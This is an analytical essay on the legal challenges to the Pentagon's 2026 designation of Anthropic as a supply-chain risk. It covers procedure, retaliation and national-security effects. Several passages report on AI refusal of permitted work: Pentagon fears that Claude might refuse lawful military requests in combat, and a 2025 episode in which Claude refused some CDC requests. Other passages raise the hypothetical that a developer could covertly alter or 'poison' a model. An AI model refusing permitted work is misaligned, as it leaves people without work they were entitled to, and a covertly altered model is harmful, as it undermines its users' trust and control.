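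However, a refusal to change course in June is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done if he had heard from Anthropic before announcing anything. In *National Tour Brokers Association v. United States* (1978), the D.C. Circuit said that people become "more close-minded and defensive" after making a final determination. By June, Hegseth had spent three months defending the designation in two courts.

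An early reply might also have narrowed the exclusion, even if it did not prevent it. Michael's memorandum relied heavily on the supposed veto, which Anthropic could have rebutted within days. Hegseth might then have worried less about models already in use and more about future ones. He could have blocked new versions of Claude while letting contractors keep the old ones for low-risk work. The majority would also have to show that this narrower exclusion was never realistic.

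The majority's reasoning also comes uncomfortably close to the officials' complaint. If nothing Anthropic said could have affected the decision, Hegseth may already have made up his mind. If he had done so because the relevant facts were beyond dispute, a hearing would have been pointless. But if he was merely determined to proceed, that is the state of mind a hearing before the decision is meant to prevent.

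Anthropic can also argue from FASCSA's wording that the court must hold the exclusion unlawful even if the procedural error was harmless. Under the statute, the court "shall hold unlawful" an exclusion that is "not in accord with procedures required by law", and the section on judicial review has no exception for harmless errors. The Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, expressly requires judges to consider whether an error was prejudicial. Congress may have left that instruction out of FASCSA on purpose, though courts often apply the harmless-error rule even when a statute doesn't mention it.

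### Due process and the court's earlier cases

Anthropic also argued that the Constitution entitled it to a hearing before the designation, whatever FASCSA allows. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Anthropic said the designation took its liberty by damaging its reputation while shutting it out of defense work, and took its property by disrupting its contracts with other businesses.

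The majority held that a hearing afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, according to the National Law Review. MeriTalk reports that the majority also relied on the Pentagon promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it. The Pentagon did give prompt notice of the exclusion, but it didn't give its reasons until March 19, which is hard to call prompt. In August the California court had ruled for Anthropic on due process in its challenge to the other designation.

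Anthropic's rehearing petition says that the panel's ruling conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents, The Vanguard USA reports. The company's opening brief relied mainly on four:

- *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980) concerned a dairy company that lost military contracts because contracting officers doubted its integrity. The court held that the company should have received notice and a chance to respond before the officers acted on those doubts.
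- *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001) concerned groups that the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations. The court held that notice and a hearing must normally come before such a designation. To postpone them, the government must show a "particularized need", and a general appeal to foreign policy or national security is not enough.
- *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010) applied the same principle when the department renewed a terrorist designation. The group had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the renewal.
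- *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) arose after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The court held that the company was entitled to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

*Ralls* is a problem for the argument that the errors were harmless. The court said in that case that denying due process violates the Constitution whether or not more process would have changed the result. So even if Hegseth would have reached the same decision under FASCSA, that alone doesn't defeat Anthropic's constitutional claim. The majority needed another reason to accept a later hearing, and it relied on the need for speed.

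The precedents do allow exceptions for emergencies. In *Bello v. Gacki* (2024), the court accepted that a target of financial sanctions could get a hearing after they were imposed, since he might otherwise have moved his assets out of reach. In the 2001 terrorism case, it acknowledged that warning a group in advance could sometimes harm national security. Neither concern applies well to Anthropic, since Hegseth himself had warned Amodei on February 24 about a designation.

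That warning also somewhat helps the government. Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon for months, met Hegseth in person and knew what he would do if it refused the contract demand. But it had not seen the accusation in Michael's memorandum that it was a "hostile party" with the means and motive to weaken military systems. The negotiations were about a contract term, so they gave Anthropic no chance to rebut that accusation.

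None of the four cases involved a product that troops were relying on in a war. A court could reasonably treat the war as the particularized need that the 2001 decision requires, which would avoid a direct conflict. But the government has to show that need, and Hegseth barely tried to in his one sentence about urgency. Unless the Pentagon gave better reasons elsewhere, Anthropic's argument about precedent is stronger than its argument that the outcome would have been different.

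Anthropic might gain little in practice from winning on this point alone. In the 2001 case, the court left the terrorist designations in force while the State Department heard from the groups, and the department then kept them on its list. The government could ask for the same arrangement here, or argue that the June reconsideration already provided it.

### What counts as pretext

The officials treat deciding first and finding reasons afterwards as the hallmark of pretext. The Supreme Court did not go that far in its main decision on pretext.

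*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said he was adding the question because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for another agency willing to request it. The Justice Department asked for it only after Ross had contacted the attorney general.

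Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Ross had the legal power and enough evidence to add the question. But the Court ruled 5–4 that the explanation about voting rights was contrived, and sent the matter back to the Commerce Department. The administration dropped the question a few weeks later. In a dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

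Under the ruling, judges normally accept an agency's stated reason if the record supports it, even if the head of the agency also had political reasons. They inquire into an official's real motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. Roberts saw nothing improper in a cabinet secretary arriving with a preferred policy and asking his staff to find legal support for it. Ross lost because the evidence did not fit the reason he gave.

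The order of events cannot prove pretext by itself. The test is whether the official already held the stated reason when making the decision. Suppose a health inspector finds rats in a restaurant kitchen on Friday, announces that the restaurant will close, and writes the report on Tuesday. If the rules require the report first, the inspector has broken them, but the rats are still the real reason for the closure. If the report instead cites a broken refrigerator that the inspector never looked at, its lateness becomes evidence of pretext.

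Hegseth seems to have actually held at least some of the reasons he gave. He had objected to a supplier's veto at the February 24 meeting, and the Pentagon's worries about missile defense and the overseas operation went back to December and January. Whether or not these fears were justified, the Pentagon did not make them up over the weekend after Hegseth's post. This is an important difference from the census case, where voting rights played no visible part in Ross's original wish for the question.

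The accusation of sabotage fits the earlier events much less well. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon never suggested during the negotiations that the company might take technical steps to disrupt the military, and Hegseth never called its models unsafe when he met Amodei. But Michael's memorandum said Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter" Claude "in advance or in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and gave no example of the company trying to. Anthropic cites the census ruling to argue that the record does not match Hegseth's explanation. That argument is persuasive about sabotage, but less so about the simpler worry that Anthropic's limits would hinder the military.

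The same passage weakens Anthropic's claim that the government replaced its original theory with a new one. The memorandum's words "in advance" can be read to cover the newer worry about limits trained into a future model, so this worry may have been part of the Pentagon's case from the start. Courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so it matters whether the Pentagon narrowed an old reason or invented a new one. The memorandum gives the government a fair argument that it narrowed an old one, although the remaining reason received much less space and evidence than the veto claim.

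The government has also admitted that the contract dispute led to the designation. In a March filing in California, it said it would not have taken the challenged actions if Anthropic had accepted its term. Ross, by contrast, had tried to conceal where the citizenship question came from. That admission makes a hidden motive harder to prove. It also helps Henderson's reading of the law, which does not depend on whether Hegseth was sincere.

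The officials believe Hegseth's real motive was to punish Anthropic for its speech. If they are right, the best evidence is what Hegseth and his department said about the company, because an official without that motive could also have announced the decision before the paperwork was ready.

### Using Claude for another six months

In his February 27 post, Hegseth also allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic argues that this disproves the emergency, because if the Pentagon could keep using a supposedly dangerous product for that long, it could have waited 30 days for the company's reply.

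The government presented the six months as a phase-out, which is a reasonable answer as far as the designation itself goes. Claude was running on classified systems, and removing it suddenly during a war might have done more harm than leaving it in place for a while longer. A hospital that loses confidence in the maker of its ventilators will probably keep using the machines until replacements arrive, and that doesn't mean its doubts are insincere.

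The government's concern about future models makes the phase-out easier to defend. The Pentagon had tested the versions it was using, and Anthropic could not change them without permission, so the Pentagon could reasonably trust them more than a version Anthropic had not yet trained.

But this also weakens the case for skipping the notice. If the danger came mainly from future models, the Pentagon could have refused to install any new version while it waited for Anthropic's reply, and begun looking for another supplier without designating anyone. The government can answer that contractors would have kept building Claude into military systems during that month, making it harder to remove. That is a real problem, but it seems too small and gradual to count as an emergency. The continued use of Claude is therefore consistent with a sincere worry about Anthropic, but much harder to reconcile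 with the claim that Hegseth had no time to hear from the company.

The Pentagon also kept negotiating. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination and hours before Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here". He may have hoped that a deal would make the designation unnecessary. If the Pentagon's objection was that Anthropic claimed a right to refuse lawful missions, a new contract could have removed that right. But a company planning sabotage could sign the contract and go ahead anyway, so Michael had little reason to seek a deal if he believed his own memorandum's description of Anthropic as a hostile party with a motive for sabotage.

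## Was the designation a punishment for what Anthropic said?

Two federal courts have disagreed on this question. On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between the company's speech and its exclusion. The former officials side with Lin, and MeriTalk reports that their brief cites her judgment.

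### The test for retaliation

No company has a constitutional right to a government contract, but the government generally may not take one away because it dislikes what the company says. The Supreme Court established this for contractors in two 1996 cases, *Umbehr*, which involved a Kansas trash hauler, and *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*. In *O'Hare*, a towing company said the city had dropped it from its list of towing companies because the owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and supported the mayor's opponent.

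A contractor has to prove that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government took action serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech caused the action. The second requirement is about an ordinary person, so Anthropic could meet it even though it has kept speaking. Both courts agreed that Anthropic met the first two requirements and disagreed only about the cause.

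Officials often act for several reasons at once. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher partly because he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and partly because he had made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that once a teacher shows that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor, the board can still win by proving it would have made the same decision without the speech. Lin applied a version of this rule and stressed that the government must show it *would* have acted anyway, not just that it could have.

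### What Hegseth and his department wrote

The former officials rely on Hegseth's February 27 post, in which he attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric," "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology." He was referring to the rhetoric of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned with the dangers of AI. Hegseth also accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and promised to replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service." An hour earlier, Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY."

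Hegseth plainly disliked Anthropic's opinions. But in the same post he demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. A buyer angry about a supplier's terms may well also insult the supplier's motives, so the insults alone do not prove that Hegseth would have accepted the same terms from a company that spoke more politely.

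Michael's memorandum is better evidence for the officials than the phrases they quote, because in it he told his own department why the risk had grown and gave Anthropic's publicity as one reason. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it claimed an "approval role" in operations. By his account, the company then used the negotiations for public relations and began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press," and finally its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active operations. The government's lawyers similarly told Lin that the Pentagon "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models," partly because of the company's public statements.

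The government can reasonably argue that what a company says is evidence of what it might do. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a defendant's words as evidence that an assault was racially motivated. The Pentagon could likewise act on a public threat by Amodei to sabotage a weapons system. But Amodei made no such threat, and in his last statement before the break he wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. A company's complaints to newspapers about a customer are very weak evidence that it will secretly damage its product.

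### Why the D.C. Circuit found no causal link

Katsas relied mainly on the timeline, in a passage that Reason reprints. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. The Pentagon included the company in the $200 million award of July 2025 and wanted to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only when the talks broke down.

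Katsas wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound basis for judging the lawfulness of federal executive action." He also thought the post was mostly about the contract, since Hegseth had called Anthropic's behavior a textbook case of how not "to do business" with the Pentagon. He concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" and that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to keep a supplier it considered a security risk.

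Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 is the most persuasive item in the timeline. It came two days before Amodei publicly refused. By the undisputed account of the meeting, its condition concerned the contract, so the threat would still have applied if Amodei had declined in a private email.

The years of good relations are weaker evidence. A different administration ran the Pentagon in 2024, so its tolerance doesn't show what Hegseth would tolerate. The majority also seems to have considered the wrong speech. At the start of the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas described it as Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology." Lin was concerned with more specific and recent speech, the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's position during the dispute. An employer might ignore a worker's articles about labor law for years and then fire him for criticizing the employer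 by name.

In his passage on free speech, Katsas also responds to Hegseth's post but not to Michael's complaint about the press. It is hard to conclude that Anthropic's speech had no causal connection to the designation when the author of the main risk analysis listed hostile publicity among the things that raised the risk. The majority's decision would have been easier to defend if it had accepted that speech played some part and held that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic anyway.

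### The California judgment

Lin worked mostly from the administrative record, the documents that an agency certifies as the basis for its decision. Michael's four-page memorandum, dated March 2 in the Pentagon's index, was the only analysis behind the designation. The record also included the formal determination, months of emails between Michael and Amodei, press articles, and a contractor's preliminary "due diligence" report of February 26, in which Lin saw no evidence of the claimed risks.

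Amodei's January essay fills 88 pages of the record, and his February interview with the *New York Times* fills another 49. The Pentagon may have included them as background, so their presence does not prove a motive. Still, it is odd for a file about the risk of sabotage to give so much space to his public statements. Lin found no sign in the record that anyone at the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, even though the military had been using Claude for about two years.

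The government also relied on an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their new deal was "just straight up lies." Lin gave the memo no weight as a reason for the designation, because the press article that revealed it was dated March 4, a day after Hegseth signed.

Lin reached the opposite conclusion from Katsas, based on several findings. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance, so they had not caused distrust on their own. The private negotiations had stayed respectful. Hegseth first raised a designation after the dispute reached the newspapers, and he and Trump announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin thought announcing them on social media before the formal process began made little sense except as a way to make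 an example of the company.

Two of Lin's inferences are open to question. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Lin took this to mean pressure through publicity. But Trump also accused the company of trying to "force them to obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution," which sounds like a complaint about the contract. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and Lin treated this as a concession that signing the contract would not have protected the company. In March the government had told her the opposite. The two positions are hard to reconcile, which damages the government's credibility, but the concession is less clear than she suggested.

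Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims too. She found that Hegseth had violated Section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. On due process, she relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labeled Hesai a "Chinese military company," and the court held that, without a particular need for urgency, the Pentagon should have let Hesai respond before labeling it. That holding is a difficulty for the September majority, which accepted a chance to respond after the exclusion.

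Lin entirely rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. She said the company had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing, and that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. This made little difference to Anthropic, because she found the agencies' compliance with the same order unlawful on free speech grounds. She also rejected its claims against a few agencies that had taken no part, such as the Social Security Administration.

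Lin decided that Anthropic should receive a declaration, vacatur of the designation, and a permanent injunction, all through a separate order. According to the Jones Walker lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), she entered final judgment and vacated the designation. She thought the injunction was also necessary because vacating the Pentagon's action would not stop other agencies from carrying out Trump's order. The injunction does not prevent the Pentagon from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

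A preliminary injunction had already restored the earlier arrangements on March 26. The government appealed it but never asked for an emergency suspension. When it asked for a seven-day pause in August, Lin refused, pointing out that the government had complied for five months without identifying any harm.

### Why the courts differed

Lin's case included Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA exclusion. The difference matters to motive because a penalty much broader than the stated problem suggests another purpose. A dispute over military contract terms explains why the Pentagon would drop Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency did, or why a company that sells boots to the Army could not buy Claude for its own accountants. The exclusion Katsas was considering is narrower and fits the government's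 explanation better.

But this difference cannot fully explain the disagreement. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and defended both with Michael's analysis, so it would be strange if he had made one to punish speech and the other only to protect the supply chain.

The judges also drew different conclusions from similar records. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem and that nothing suggested malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited refusals to researchers at one agency as support for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse in combat. This was apparently the same episode.

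The burden of proof probably mattered more. Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the same actions without Anthropic's criticism. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, and he stopped when he found that it had not. When the evidence is mixed, Lin's approach will tend to favor Anthropic and Katsas's the Pentagon.

Lin also considered the more flexible test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a teacher had criticized his school board in a letter to a newspaper. The test lets courts weigh a public employee's speech against the government's needs as an employer, and *Umbehr* extended it to contractors. Lin held that it did not apply, because banning other companies from dealing with Anthropic goes well beyond managing a contract. The government's lawyer conceded at the July hearing that the test covers only decisions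 about keeping or ending contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*, since the measures far exceeded any risk. Her main reason for not applying the test would be less convincing for the FASCSA exclusion alone, which is closer to an ordinary purchasing decision.

The courts also differed on how much to defer to the government on national security. The majority gave the Pentagon broad deference on the risk from Claude, and Steptoe reads the opinion as favoring the government even where FASCSA is ambiguous. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on security but wrote that this "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics." Thayer, who supports the Pentagon, agreed with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security." Whether a defense secretary acted because of a danger or because of a newspaper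 interview is a question of motive, which courts regularly decide in employment cases.

At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer declined to say yes or no.

### Can the refusal and the explanation be separated?

Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, described Anthropic as claiming that it was punished for "publicly expressing" its views and "sticking to" them. Expressing a view is speech, but sticking to it when offered a contract means refusing the contract. In March, Dorf on Law questioned whether the government was retaliating for speech at all.

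The First Amendment probably doesn't protect Anthropic's refusal by itself. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the ban on openly gay service members, and a federal law threatened their universities' funding if they did so. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that turning recruiters away was conduct and that outsiders understood it as a protest only because the schools explained it. Withholding certain uses of Claude looks similar. The towing company in *O'Hare* had a stronger claim because the city had demanded political support, while the Pentagon demanded a product without restrictions.

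Anthropic did not always distinguish its refusal to remove safety limits from its speech about that refusal. In its emergency motion in the D.C. Circuit, it called the designation retaliation for refusing to remove the limits from Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The former officials made the distinction more carefully in their April brief, which the Society for the Rule of Law excerpts. They wrote that the Pentagon may decline to buy from Anthropic if it prefers another product, but may not punish the company for its speech or its "conscientious beliefs" about the dangers of some uses. By that reasoning, punishing Anthropic for explaining its refusal would be unlawful even if the refusal itself was unprotected.

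The timing doesn't show whether the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing the term or for criticizing the Pentagon's demand, because Amodei did both in the same statement on February 26. Periods when Anthropic did only one of these things are more useful evidence. Anthropic spoke publicly about AI safety throughout 2025 without penalty, which supports the government's case. But it also resisted the term privately that fall without being penalized. This supports Anthropic's case, though the talks were still open and the refusal was not final.

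The most informative comparison would be with a supplier that gave a final refusal of the term but did not publicize it. If Hegseth had designated that company too, Anthropic's claim would be very weak. But he told Amodei in February that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised such concerns, so there was apparently no such supplier.

The government's best evidence would be an internal plan, written before the dispute became public, to designate any AI supplier that rejected the term. Hegseth's January 9 memorandum helps somewhat because it required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, whatever the supplier's opinions. But a company that rejects a mandatory term usually loses the contract, so the government still has to explain why this refusal led to a designation.

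The designation has one plausible explanation, that nothing else could keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin found no mention of this in Michael's memorandum. If Michael had given this reason in March, the step from a refused term to a designation would look much more like procurement and less like punishment. Earlier drafts of the memorandum would also be useful, especially if they showed that Michael recommended the same action before he added the complaint about the press.

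The government argued that if it had really objected to Anthropic's speech, it would not have kept negotiating after the company's public statements. Lin answered that two things were going on at once, and that the Pentagon might have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. That is possible, but Michael's "very close" email fits the government's account at least as well, because a new contract could have resolved an objection to Anthropic's refusal of a term without undoing a month of bad publicity.

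In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, accepted that the president would have issued an executive order even without hostility to unions. The hostile remarks were in a separate sheet of talking points, and the order itself had a legitimate basis in national security. Lin found Anthropic's case different because Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company in the same posts that announced the penalties.

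On the public evidence, the refusal was almost certainly necessary for the designation, since the government said in March that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted the term. But that doesn't prove a silent refusal would have been enough. Anthropic's speech probably made the response broader and more public, and Lin's finding of retaliation is strongest for the government-wide ban and the ban on commercial dealings. The FASCSA exclusion is a closer question. The February ultimatum suggests Hegseth would have imposed it anyway, while Michael's memorandum suggests that criticism in the press helped lead officials to treat a contract dispute as a security threat. If the government has to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, it has not clearly proved it.

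## Does excluding Anthropic weaken or protect national security?

The former officials argue that the exclusion deprives the Pentagon of a leading AI model while it competes with China, alienates the maker of Claude Mythos, and discourages other developers from keeping safeguards. The Pentagon contends that the military is safer without a supplier that might refuse its requests during a war.

The Pentagon stopped using Claude itself and also designated Anthropic, a step that keeps Claude out of contractors' defense work too. Both sides tend to treat these two decisions as one. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thought the correct response was "to just cancel the contract and walk away." The Pentagon could have gained some of the benefits it describes, such as a choice of suppliers, without designating Anthropic.

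### A tool that may refuse

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, has explained the Pentagon's fear mostly in interviews. He told the All-In podcast on March 6 that when Anthropic asked Palantir about the capture of Maduro, he wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened" during the next such raid and left troops at risk (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). He said that when he told Hegseth, the department's leaders had a "whoa moment" about how much they depended on one company. In the same episode, he said he wanted a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle" (Gairola, 2026).

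A refusal is more dangerous in combat than in an office. An analyst whose chatbot declines to summarize a report can reword the request or just read the report. On another podcast, Ruthless, Michael described a drone swarm approaching a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, while AI sorts the decoys from the real drones and helps aim a laser at them. There would be no time to reword a request in that situation. But in the transcript published in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), Michael says Anthropic's negotiators thought they could work on that case. The example therefore shows why a refusal would be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have refused.

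CDR Salamander, a pseudonymous military blogger who served in Kabul, compares Anthropic's limits to the "national caveats" that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. A commander might have 2,500 allied soldiers in a district but be able to send only 100 on combat missions. Planners hated these rules, but the alliance kept the troops, presumably because limited help was better than none. A commander can also plan around a caveat that is clear in advance.

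Anthropic's two restrictions may not have been very clear. In February a senior administration official told Axios that there was a lot of gray area in what counted as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The Pentagon would therefore have to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. This is a better objection than the drone swarm, because it applies even if Anthropic would have approved nearly every use.

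Michael also compared Claude to an aircraft, saying on Ruthless that when the military buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer doesn't tell it where to fly. That is a fair objection to the surveillance restriction, which concerned the purpose of the work rather than Claude's ability to do it. It is a weaker objection to the weapons restriction. Manufacturers do set limits on an aircraft's speed and load, and air forces mostly respect them because the manufacturer knows when the wings will fail. Amodei similarly defended the weapons restriction by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough.

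Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, objects more generally to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the institute argued that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on access can endanger an operation even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The Pentagon made the same point in March, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), when it called the use of technology "for all lawful purposes" the "one fundamental principle" at stake.

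The word "embedded" matters to this argument. A company that declines to sell the military a product is not part of the chain of command. A refusal starts to resemble a veto only when troops already depend on the product and have no replacement. That was roughly the situation in January 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon needed more suppliers. "I want all of them," he said on All-In, because "I need redundancy." Redundancy is a reason to add other models, but it also makes Anthropic less dangerous, because an operator with three models can switch when one refuses. The Pentagon can answer that switching only helps when a model refuses openly, since an operator won't know to switch away from one that is quietly giving bad answers. Michael raised that possibility too, saying that a rogue developer could "poison the model"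 or train it to hallucinate on purpose. But there is very little evidence that Anthropic planned anything like that.

His other argument concerns contractors. In a March interview with CNBC, quoted in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, he said that a policy preference "baked into the model" pollutes the supply chain and could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armor. It is hard to see how a ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would make body armor less effective. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), so companies that make weapons can't use Claude for their main work.

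That seems to describe the contract Michael inherited in 2025 better than it describes Anthropic's final offer. He says the inherited contract had 25 pages of restrictions, while the final offer had only two restrictions. He may have a point about contractors that buy the ordinary commercial version of Claude, because Anthropic's commercial policy is stricter than its policy for Pentagon work. The Pentagon could have addressed that by asking Anthropic to extend the looser policy to those contractors.

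### The move to other suppliers

The Pentagon found other suppliers quickly. At a Politico conference in the spring, Michael listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as companies that had agreed to deploy AI on classified networks, MeriTalk reports. "The whole industry agrees," he said, "except for one." But some of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing and don't develop a frontier model of their own, so the list overstates how many substitutes for Claude there are.

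Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models by September 10 (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Palantir's work on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence and targeting data, had moved "months ago." On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, and a spokesperson told MeriTalk the same (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

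*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, also cites former defense officials and contractors who said the military was still using Claude a week earlier. They said it was helping with intelligence and with operations against Iran, including through Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's "months ago," unless Palantir had moved its main work off Claude while some users stayed on it. Either way, the Pentagon missed Hegseth's late-August deadline by more than a month and, during a war, kept relying on the supplier it had called a risk to its operations.

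The clearest evidence of lost capability comes from the first weeks. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes staff going back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel and programmers frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were delaying the change, hoping the two sides would settle. But the senior official who described the programmers' frustration also said they shouldn't rely on a single tool.

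Much of this cost came from the work built around Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple. The difficulty is in rewiring everything connected to them. Maven, for example, used prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software. These costs are mostly one-time and would also have arisen if the Pentagon had left Claude for a better or cheaper model, though it could then have chosen a quieter time than the first months of a war.

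Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon says it moved nearly everything in about seven months. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or officials may have shortened the certification checks. If they did, the exclusion created its own security risk, because those checks exist to catch unreliable software before the military depends on it.

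It is less clear whether the military now has worse AI. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the users may have been comparing new software with old. At the same conference, an unnamed official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents or connect AI to their email, restrictions that would have slowed Claude too.

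For the competition with China, what matters is how much better Claude is than the best American model the Pentagon can still use. That gap is probably small in most months, and the officials' argument is weaker than it would have been in January, when the Pentagon had no alternative. But Michael himself told reporters that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week." If the Pentagon believes this, it should be reluctant to exclude any leading developer for long, because it can't know who will be ahead next year. With Anthropic excluded, the Pentagon can't switch to Claude when Claude is ahead, and counting migrated workloads doesn't measure that loss.

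### Claude Mythos and the government

Mythos is the most awkward part of the dispute for the government, but it only partly supports the former officials' argument, because parts of the government have kept using the model.

Two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that in April the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA had access through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that gave selected organizations the model so they could find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Mythos "throughout the whole period of the controversy."

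In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later told Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in an authorized test. This did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Even by this more modest account, the model is useful for defense, because finding a weakness first gives defenders a chance to fix it.

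The one reported interruption came from a June order unrelated to the designation. The administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by switching them off for every customer. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 as a result, though one source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). On July 1, Anthropic announced that it had restored access after the government lifted the controls (Edwards, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

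The government can also seek this ability from other companies. In a letter quoted by the Associated Press, more than 100 cybersecurity experts opposed the June order and wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good." They had a reason to play down the difference, because restricting Mythos makes less sense if other models can do the same work. But Michael also called Mythos "the first of many," and by then OpenAI had announced a competitor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

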